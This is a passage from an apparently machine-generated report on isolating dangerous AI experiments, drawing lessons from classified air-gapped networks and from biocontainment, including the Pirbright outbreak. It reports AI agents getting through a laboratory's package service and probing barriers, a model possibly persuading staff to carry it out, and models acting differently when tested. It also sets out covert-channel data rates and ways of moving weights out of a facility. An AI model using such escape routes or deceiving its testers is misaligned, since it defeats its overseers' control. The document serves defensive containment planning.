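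| Outsiders | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Its own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto but can narrowly redact |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Less than METR |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |

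Assessors who work inside a company could ease the export problem, because they can read the logs on site and publish only their conclusions. But employee-level access may not cover the most dangerous experiments, since most employees at an SL5 site could not enter a Red Zone without an escort.

An assessor's agreed scope matters as much as its access. METR and Redwood Research's review of the July incident excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. An assessor with a similar scope could study a model's behaviour in detail without checking whether the firewall was on. OpenAI has argued that the most useful evaluation reports specify what claim the test was designed to support. A report on isolation could do this by listing which barriers the assessor checked, on which dates and from which logs.

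Delaying publication is reasonable while a company repairs a flaw that the report would reveal. A delay is harder to justify if other laboratories depend on the same equipment or evaluator, as they did with Irregular, because those laboratories may need the warning immediately.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work without common standards.

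The terms on what these auditors may see and publish do not seem to be public yet. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, critics may raise the same doubts they raised about Kratos, which Microsoft hired to assess its defence cloud. Giving auditors the original logs instead of a company's summary would help, because a second auditor could then check the first one's conclusions against the same evidence.

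## What classified computing shows about air gaps

Auditors have few precedents in AI for judging whether an experiment stayed isolated, but governments have inspected and approved isolated computers for decades. Secrets have still leaked from these systems and malware has still got in, and officials have published some details of these failures.

### How a classified network works

The United States keeps separate networks for different levels of secrecy. The military's SIPRNet carries material up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. People often call such networks air-gapped because they are separate from the internet, but they can reach around the world over encrypted lines, and guarded devices connect some of them to less secret networks.

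Before a system can hold secrets, its owner has to document its security measures and have an assessor test them. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system. The authorisation covers a particular configuration, so a significant change needs another review. The room that houses the system needs its own accreditation, under rules such as ICD 705.

Users need both a clearance, granted after a background investigation, and a "need to know" the particular information. The need to know is harder to enforce on a large shared network because an administrator may not know what each user's job requires.

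Staff label disks and drives with the classification level of the system they have been in. A blank disk put into a Secret computer normally becomes Secret too, because the computer may have written something to it. To move data between levels, staff use a cross-domain solution, an approved device that checks each file against strict rules and may also hold it until a person approves its release.

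The direction of a transfer matters. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organisation MITRE expressed the military's secrecy rule mathematically. Let *L*(*s*) be the level of a user or program *s*, and *L*(*o*) the level of a file *o*. Then:

- *s* may read *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*o*)
- *s* may write to *o* only if *L*(*o*) ≥ *L*(*s*)

The second condition stops a program that has read a secret from copying it into a less secret file. Together, the two conditions let information flow up to a more secret level but never down. In practice, some information has to come down, such as a warning for an ally who has no access to the network, so somebody with authority has to approve an exception.

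The rule does not protect a secret system against bad data from less secret systems. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, proposed a reverse rule to prevent tampering: an untrusted program may not write to trusted files, and a trusted program may not read untrusted ones. A high-risk AI experiment is both secret and untrusted, so both rules forbid it to send anything to ordinary systems, and every result, even a test score, needs an exception.

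### Infected drives

In 2008, somebody in the Middle East used a flash drive to move data from an unclassified US military network to a classified one. The drive carried agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer). William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the infection two years later. CHDS, a US centre for homeland security studies, quoted him as saying, "We did not think our classified networks could be penetrated."

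The secrecy rule permits a transfer in that direction. *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (Route Fifty, 2010) describes the worm as relatively unsophisticated. The department had 15,000 networks and 7 million computing devices, according to *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010), an official report of Lynn's disclosure. Lynn called the incident the most significant breach ever of US military computers.

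How much harm the worm did is less clear. Lynn said it created "a digital beachhead" from which data "could be transferred" to foreign servers (Associated Press, 2010), which does not confirm that any data was stolen. He also did not say how long the worm had spread before anyone noticed. Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* reports doubts that a foreign intelligence agency was responsible. If the doubters are right, the worm got into the classified networks without anyone having aimed it at them.

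The military banned flash drives in November 2008 and later allowed them again under restrictions. It also made security updates mandatory and sped up the installation of software that scans each computer for threats.

The Stuxnet worm sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection. It probably arrived on USB drives, through Iranian contractors. International inspectors' records suggest that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. A Belarusian antivirus company found the worm in June 2010, about a year after its makers released the version that spread widely. Researchers later traced an earlier version to at least 2007. Most experts hold the United States and Israel responsible, though neither has officially acknowledged it.

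Stuxnet needed no outside instructions once it was in the Natanz plant, because its makers had programmed the whole attack in advance. But they did not contain it well, and by September 2010 it had infected around 100,000 computers, almost all of which had nothing to do with the plant.

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 sets of malicious software then known to target air-gapped networks, which had appeared over 15 years. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap. In most cases, the attackers first infected an ordinary connected computer, and the software there waited for someone to plug in a drive. In the rest, the attackers seemed to need an accomplice on site. About half of the 17 could only bring data out, so the attackers could not send new orders and the software carried out tasks fixed in advance.

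Several of the 17 operated for many years before anyone exposed them. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send back, and an air-gapped computer sends none, so the true number of such tools is probably higher than ESET's count. The attacks have also continued. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that had targeted isolated systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus since at least August 2019. The group also attacked a government organisation in an EU country several times between May 2022 and March 2024.

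### People who carried secrets out

Air gaps offer little protection against authorised users. The three best-known American leaks of recent years all came from people with clearances.

| Person | Job | What left | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | More than 700,000 files | Under five months, to May 2010 |
| Edward Snowden | Contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii | About 1.5 million documents, according to the House intelligence committee | About 11 months, to June 2013 |
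| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard computer technician in Massachusetts | Hundreds of documents | More than a year, to April 2023 |

The public record suggests that the authorities learned of the Manning, Snowden and Teixeira leaks from outside the classified networks. An online acquaintance reported Manning, newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents, and Teixeira's documents spread from a private chat group to the wider internet. Snowden has disputed official estimates of how many documents he took.

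*Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*, a blog post by emptywheel, points out that Manning was suspected of copying entire databases to removable media even though the military had banned thumb drives in response to agent.btz. Manning later admitted to using recordable discs, which the analysts' computers could still write to.

In autumn 2022, Teixeira's supervisors told him to stop taking notes on classified material and to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his job. An Air Force inquiry found that some staff had deliberately failed to report all they knew, and that full reporting would probably have ended the leaks several months earlier.

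These cases may make discovery look faster than it usually is, because published leaks attract attention, while spies try to keep their thefts secret. The FBI did not arrest Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents, until 2001, about 22 years after he first sold secrets to Moscow. He had searched the bureau's case database for signs of an investigation. A foreign state that stole a model's weights would probably also try to hide the theft, unlike Snowden.

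The large size of a weight file would do little to stop such a thief, because a pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes and avoids any limit on the network connection. Searches at the door and computers without usable ports therefore matter as much as the network limit.

### Approved transfers and maintenance

Staff had ordinary reasons to move files, and the attackers used the same route. Neither agent.btz nor most of the malware in ESET's survey needed anyone to break the rules deliberately.

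Maintenance also regularly creates ways into isolated networks. In 2018, officials at the US Department of Homeland Security said that Russian hackers had reached isolated networks at American electricity companies by first breaking into trusted suppliers. Some suppliers had special access to update software and diagnose faults. These networks were not classified, but the same conflict between isolation and access arises wherever outsiders maintain isolated equipment, as it did with Microsoft's digital escorts.

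ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports, or at least leaving them only on machines that need them. It also recommends cleaning each drive before it goes into an isolated computer, preventing programs from running directly from drives, and regularly examining the isolated machines for malware. An AI laboratory could apply all of this advice, but it would not be enough for transfers out of the isolated computers, because removing known viruses from a drive does not show whether a program written by a model is safe to run outside.

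### Radio, sound, light and heat

Every working computer gives off some energy, and an eavesdropper may be able to use it to work out what the computer is doing. According to a history declassified by the NSA, engineers at Bell Telephone discovered this problem in an encryption machine during the Second World War. To convince the army, they recorded signals from a military code centre from inside a building about 25 metres away, and recovered about three-quarters of the text.

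TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and prevention of such leaks. Its rules call for metal shielding, filters on power lines and enough guarded space around the equipment to keep a receiver at a distance. They also call for separating "red" equipment, which handles unencrypted secrets, from "black" equipment, which does not, because a signal may pass between them through neighbouring cables. Thiergart and colleagues add protected distribution systems, which guard the cables between nearby secure areas against tampering.

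The engineers at Bell exploited a side channel, whereas most recent laboratory work concerns covert channels, for which an attacker must first put software on the isolated computer to send a signal. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has published many of these demonstrations. In *SmartAttack* (2025), he tested sending data at about 20 bits per second using ultrasound that a smartwatch can pick up. *RAMBO* (2024) reports sending hundreds of bits per second by radio to a nearby receiver.

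The table compares how long it would take to send a 256-bit encryption key and a terabyte of weights. The radio figure assumes 500 bits per second, and the figures for light and heat come from earlier experiments by Guri's group.

| Medium | Approximate range | Data rate | Time for the key | Time for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light from a disk drive's indicator | Tens of metres, with a clear view | 4,000 bits per second | Under 0.1 seconds | 63 years |
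| Radio | A few metres | 500 bits per second | 0.5 seconds | 500 years |
| Ultrasound | A few metres | 20 bits per second | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |
| Heat | 40 centimetres | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | Over 100 million years |

At these rates, the channels are almost useless for stealing a large model, but most of them could leak a password or a key while a visitor walks past. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key.

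In *SmartAttack*, the attacker has to infect the watch as well as the computer. ESET found no actual or suspected use of covert radio, sound, light or heat by the malware it surveyed, and it advises defenders to deal with USB drives first. That is good advice for most organisations, but the survey covers only known malware and leaves out tampered hardware. Soviet intelligence hid radio transmitters in 16 typewriters at US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad, and the first had been there for about eight years when the NSA found them in 1984.

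Getting hostile software onto an isolated computer is normally the hard part of an attack, but in a hacking test the laboratory puts a capable model there itself. The model would still need a receiver within range and somebody or something outside that could interpret the signal. A laboratory can make such a leak much less likely by keeping phones, watches and other wireless devices out of the room, which costs far less than shielding the room.

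### Frontier models on classified networks

Frontier models now run on some classified networks. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer the lab had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories share it for work that includes studying how plutonium ages.

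An OpenAI representative delivered the model weights by hand in May 2025, arriving with armed guards and locked metal briefcases, according to Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The same passage puts the move to a secure network in August, later than the laboratory's announcement implies.

On 1 May 2026, the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced deals with eight companies in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would provide AI for networks at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to Secret, and at the more restricted Level 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the department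 would use the tools.

Agencies can also train models in isolation. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that lets US agencies adapt Nvidia's open models on their own isolated computers and keep the resulting weights. The original weights are public, so the agency mainly has to protect what its own data adds to them.

Anthropic is missing from the May agreements because of a contract dispute. The company wanted to rule out the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).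 Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake.

The dispute shows a drawback of isolation for the developer. Staff without a clearance cannot inspect a classified network, so the developer has to rely largely on its contract and on what the customer chooses to share. If the model misbehaved there, the people who knew it best might not be able to read the logs.

Restricted systems can also be frustrating to use. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems. This is only one person's estimate, but a gap that large would give staff a reason to take work to less secure tools. The official also complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work. But according to the May announcement, the platform had hundreds of thousands of agents, so access may have varied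 between users.

These announcements describe finished models that help cleared staff, or further training of open models. None describes a high-risk experiment in which a model is tested with its safeguards off. They also don't show that the computers could resist the strongest attackers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* judged that no existing facility could fully use frontier AI while defending it against the most capable states. It proposed small pilot sites that would run models but not train them from scratch, followed by full-scale sites that would cost tens of billions of dollars.

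### What carries over to AI experiments

The rules for media and people carry over most directly. A laboratory can label every drive, allow transfers only at a guarded station and require a second person to approve them. It can also keep its isolated network much smaller than a military one. Agent.btz could spread widely because the classified networks connected so many machines. An experiment in one room needs fewer drives, users and maintenance visits, all of which were routes in or out in the cases above.

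Accreditation is harder to copy because it suits office systems that change slowly, whereas researchers may alter their code several times a day. A laboratory could instead have an official approve the outer boundary and let researchers change what is inside it. Any change to the boundary, such as a new package service, would need another review. OpenAI rebuilt its package service within about a day in July 2026, and agents soon got through it again.

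The largest difference from AI experiments is that classified systems mostly protect passive data from people. Malware can actively try to escape, but about half of the tools ESET studied could not receive new commands behind an air gap, so they could only do what their makers had planned. A capable model can make new plans without outside instructions, so cutting its link to an outside controller achieves much less than it would against ordinary malware.

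Reviewing what leaves is also harder for an AI experiment. An officer who releases part of a secret report can usually see from its markings which paragraphs are secret, and can ask the author about the rest. A model's output has no such markings, and asking the model may not reliably identify the dangerous parts. Weights are even harder to review, because a reviewer cannot read them or cut out the sensitive numbers.

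In some ways a model is easier to contain than human insiders such as Manning, Snowden and Teixeira, who could go home at the end of a shift. A model behind a real air gap cannot leave unless a person or a device carries something out for it, so the staff become the most likely route. A model might persuade one of them to help, or write a program so useful that somebody copies it to another network. Clearances would reduce the first risk, but a loyal employee could easily copy the program.

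A laboratory can also monitor a model far more closely than an employer can monitor its staff. It can record every command, stop the model at any moment and repeat the same test. It can also use copies of the model to attack the barriers, as OpenAI did in October. Nevo wants the government to stage attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using break-ins, deception of staff and insiders' passwords as well as hacking. These exercises would test the drives, doors and people, which the classified record suggests are an air gap's weak points.

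## What biological containment shows

Microbiology may be a closer guide to containing an AI model than classified networks are, because microbes, unlike secrets, can spread by themselves.

### Biosafety levels

American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. Each adds equipment, building features and working rules to the level below.

| Level | Typical agents | Main precautions |
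|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Open benches, handwashing, protective clothing |
| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate danger, such as salmonella | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could splash or spray |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious disease if inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Two sets of doors, and air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal agents with few or no treatments, such as Ebola | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

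Staff choose the biosafety level (BSL) before work starts, and they consider the planned procedure as well as the biological agent. Growing a large amount of a microbe, or turning it into a fine spray, is riskier than handling a small sample. A laboratory may therefore be able to prepare a tuberculosis patient's sample at BSL-2 but need BSL-3 to grow the bacteria.

The right level also depends on which harm the scale measures. *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), a news release from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, lists four hazard groups based on the danger to healthy humans. Foot-and-mouth disease mainly affects cattle, pigs and sheep, so Britain ranked its virus on a separate scale for animal diseases. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) reports that the virus was in Category 4, the strictest on that scale. RAND's security levels are similarly narrow because they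 cover only theft.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023, Anthropic loosely adapted the biosafety levels into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. More capable models would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause.

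Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Its main chapters cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. An appendix, "Notes on ASLs", now covers the levels, so the company has kept the biological vocabulary but no longer builds the document around it.

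### Computer rules for pathogen laboratories

US law has a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. A laboratory that holds any of them needs a written security plan, and part of that plan concerns computers. Under section 73.11 of title 42 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the laboratory must:

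- isolate outside connections to the systems that manage security for its registered space, or admit only authorised users whose identity it has checked
- give each user only the access that their job requires
- protect its systems from malicious code
- update its software regularly
- have backup measures in case door controls or cameras fail

An air gap is therefore one option, not a requirement. The Agriculture Department's parallel rule in the eCFR also allows connections that "are isolated or have controls".

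The *Information Systems Guidance* (2012) from the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules, lets a laboratory refer to its parent organisation's computer policies instead of writing its own. This saves work, but a university's general policy may not suit a laboratory that handles anthrax.

A companion document on hardware, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Information Systems Security Controls Guidance*, warns that a USB drive that has been used on an internet-connected computer can infect an isolated network, as happened to the US military in 2008. It also lists the risk of someone copying security information onto a flash drive. Laboratories already have to report suspicious people and activities, and the guidance extends this duty to computer systems.

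These rules are a weak precedent for leaving an AI experiment connected. They protect door locks, inventories and security plans, which a hacker might use to find a pathogen or open a door. The hacker cannot download the pathogen, but in an AI experiment the dangerous thing is on the computers. The rules were not written for AI, so this conclusion is an inference from their purpose.

### The record of accidents

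*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents involving pathogens that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards. The consequences varied greatly. Some incidents were deliberate attacks, but accidents in research laboratories make up the largest group.

| Incident | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, worldwide, 1977–78 | Human activity reintroduced an old strain, perhaps through a laboratory or a vaccine trial | Millions of infections |
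| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | The virus reached a photographer who worked a floor above the laboratory, by an unknown route | One death |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Staff at a Soviet weapons plant removed a filter for cleaning, and a miscommunication left it off | More than 100 deaths, by one account |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Two researchers caught the virus | Six or 11 further infections, depending on the source, and one death |
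| Anthrax, Oakland, 2004 | Researchers received live bacteria that they believed were dead | 49 of 50 injected mice died, but no people fell ill |
| Influenza, worldwide, 2004–05 | A company put the 1957 pandemic strain in test kits | Thousands of laboratories received it, with no known infections |

Needle injuries and airborne droplets caused many of the other accidents. In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis while cleaning a "foolproof" chamber that a professor there had invented for experiments with airborne germs. Often nobody could find a cause. Routine blood tests also revealed past infections in workers who had never noticed an accident.

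The total of 71 includes missing samples, exposures that infected nobody and infections that never left the building, so it is not a count of escapes. It also cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, because the list does not record how much work laboratories did.

The list of 71 incidents is also certainly incomplete. Manheim and Lewis did not search systematically and relied mainly on sources in English. Workers may not report incidents because they fear blame, laboratories may fear losing funds, and governments hide weapons programmes. A separate review of medical papers had found only three of the 71 incidents. In Belgium, where only three laboratory infections were publicly known, an anonymous survey covering 2007 to 2012 found between 74 and 95 more.

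Since 2008, American laboratories have reported hundreds of possible releases of select agents each year. About 1 per cent led to infections, many without symptoms. Manheim and Lewis think reports rose because reporting improved, while accidents probably held steady or fell. They consider the risk from laboratory accidents clear but small. However, an average year is a poor guide to the worst case, because the influenza epidemic of 1977 infected far more people than all the other incidents together.

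The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) is more pessimistic. It argues that human error undermines claims that well-designed BSL-3 and BSL-4 buildings will prevent releases, and that training probably cannot remove the risk. Some of the incidents support this view. At Sverdlovsk, for example, the release happened after somebody had removed the filter.

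### The leaking drains at Pirbright

In 2007, Pirbright in Surrey was the only site in Britain permitted to handle live foot-and-mouth virus. A public research council owned the land and leased it to the Institute for Animal Health, which studied and diagnosed animal diseases. The institute sublet part of the site to Merial, a vaccine manufacturer. Callaghan's (2007) review of the regulation of animal pathogens also mentions Stabilitech, a small company working inside the institute's laboratory.

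The institute and Merial used the same strain on very different scales. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) reports that the institute's researchers handled small amounts in safety cabinets, while Merial grew the virus in 6,000-litre batches. Merial started two of these batches in mid-July.

Both organisations disinfected their liquid waste before it entered the drains. The waste then flowed to a treatment plant more than 50 years old, where the institute added caustic soda and held it for 24 hours to kill any remaining virus. Regulators counted the drains as part of the site's Category 4 containment because the waste in them might still be infectious.

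Merial treated its waste with citric acid, but nobody had tested how well the acid worked on the thick debris left over from vaccine production. Spratt calculated that even if it destroyed 99.99 per cent of the virus in the debris, about a billion infectious units from the two batches could still have entered the drain. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), citing the official investigation, reported that the company had nevertheless complied with its duty to treat waste before discharging it.

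Investigators found cracked pipes, invading tree roots and unsealed manholes. The Health and Safety Executive concluded that contaminated water had probably leaked into the soil, and that heavy rain in July might have made a release more likely. Builders were working near the drains, and the site did not adequately control or record their vehicles. On 20 and 25 July, lorries carrying uncovered soil from the site drove along the lane leading to the cattle on the first infected farm.

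On 29 July the farmer noticed a sick animal, and tests confirmed the disease on 3 August. If the lorries carried the virus, it had been outside for between nine and 14 days by then. The farmer, about 4.5 kilometres away, raised the alarm, rather than any monitoring at Pirbright. Scientists at the institute identified the strain on 4 August, which made the site the likely source.

The disease reached eight farms, and officials had 2,160 animals slaughtered. On 8 September the chief veterinary officer declared the outbreak over, but a new case appeared four days later. On 17 September, vets found another infected farm, where the animals' wounds were more than ten days old, so the virus had probably been there, unnoticed, when the officer declared the outbreak over. The last European export restrictions ended on 31 December.

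People at Pirbright had known for years that the drains needed work, and letters about replacing them went back to 2003. The institute, Merial, the research council and the environment department (Defra) could not agree on the cost, the design or how much of the pipe Merial was responsible for. Plans to rebuild the whole site complicated the decision. The institute's safety officer pressed for funding for four years without success.

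Not everyone responsible for safety knew of the danger, either. Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus was entering the drain, but the institute's safety officer did not know this. Defra's inspector did know, and expressed confidence to Anderson that the final treatment would kill the virus. That treatment could not protect against a leak before the virus reached the treatment plant.

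Defra licensed and inspected the site and also funded much of the institute's work, which Spratt saw as a possible conflict of interest. Defra's routine inspections did not test the equipment. The *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills quotes Callaghan's view that an independent regulator would have "taken steps to ensure the drains were functioning properly". The Health and Safety Executive later took over inspections and has since prosecuted the site's operator, now called The Pirbright Institute, for licence breaches that released no virus. A court fined the institute £22,000.

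Escape through the drains remains the most likely explanation, but it has not been proven. Genetic tests pointed to Pirbright but could not reliably distinguish Merial's virus from the institute's, and Spratt had no direct evidence of virus in the soil.

Merial regained its licence on 6 November 2007, after improvements to the drains. On 19 November a faulty valve released live virus into the drains, which this time contained it. But the institute told Anderson that it had not known Merial had resumed production, even though the licence required the two organisations to agree on how to share information.

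### What Pirbright means for shared facilities

Spratt advised that laboratories working on very different scales should not share anything critical to safety. If they must share, each needs to understand the other's risks, and their safety officers need to talk regularly. The preferred arrangement for Pirbright was to make each organisation entirely responsible for its own safety.

A similar weakness appears in OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI's package service was meant to supply software and the drains were meant to carry waste, but both had become part of the containment. Although the inquiries did not consider computing, the two cases suggest that an AI laboratory should list every shared service a dangerous experiment can reach and treat each one as a barrier that needs its own owner, budget and tests. If the laboratory rents its building, the contract can assign responsibility for repairs.

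Scale also matters for such services. Disinfection that worked for the institute's small samples was inadequate for the thousands of litres at Merial. A laboratory that wants to run many more agents in an experiment should therefore reassess the shared services first, even if the model has not changed.

### How far the comparison holds

The case for borrowing from biology, which Anthropic acted on in 2023, is essentially that safeguards should become stricter as the danger grows and should be ready before the work begins. Both fields also rely on layered barriers, drills, incident reports and inspectors. At Pirbright in November, a second layer did contain the failure of the first. But the SL5 standard for AI security treats a misaligned model as an insider threat, which implies that the model, unlike a virus, may act on purpose.

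The rest of the comparison is inference from the two records. It suggests that biological practice is more useful for organising people than for estimating how likely a model is to escape.

**Searching for gaps.** Spratt judged an airborne escape from Pirbright very unlikely because it required a leak inside the laboratory, a failure of two air filters in a row and wind in the right direction. If each condition had an independent 1 in 100 chance of occurring on a given day, all three would coincide on only one day in a million. A model can probe repeatedly and combine the flaws it finds, as some agents did in OpenAI's October test, so multiplying the odds in this way could greatly underestimate its chance of escape.

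But biologists also have to guard against people who look for gaps in containment. US investigators concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a government researcher with access to the bacteria. Spratt found that a determined worker could probably have removed virus from Pirbright. Background checks and careful inventories are more relevant to that threat than air filters, and an AI laboratory needs similar measures for its staff.

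Scientists had studied foot-and-mouth virus for decades and knew that symptoms usually appear within two to 14 days, that the virus survives for up to three days on summer soil and that strong alkali destroys it. They could therefore set quarantine periods and choose treatments in advance. Nobody has equivalent figures for a model that is still in training, and its abilities may change when researchers give it new tools. A laboratory could set the initial containment level for the strongest abilities the model might plausibly gain, then test the model during the run.

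Biologists can also be wrong about what they are handling, as the researchers in Oakland were about whether their anthrax was alive. But they could have checked by trying to grow a sample. Tests of a model are less conclusive because the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Viruses need living hosts to copy themselves and decay outside them, so officials could end the outbreak by slaughtering infected herds and use blood tests to check that no infection remained. Stolen weights do not decay, and no survey could establish that every copy was gone, so an AI laboratory has to rely more on preventing the first escape.

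Copying also helps the defender, who can test the barriers with copies of the model and then delete the copies. Biologists would not test a drain with live virus, but they can often use a safe substitute. At Pirbright, a routine survey of the pipes would probably have been enough to find the damage, since the survey that investigators commissioned after the outbreak found it quickly.
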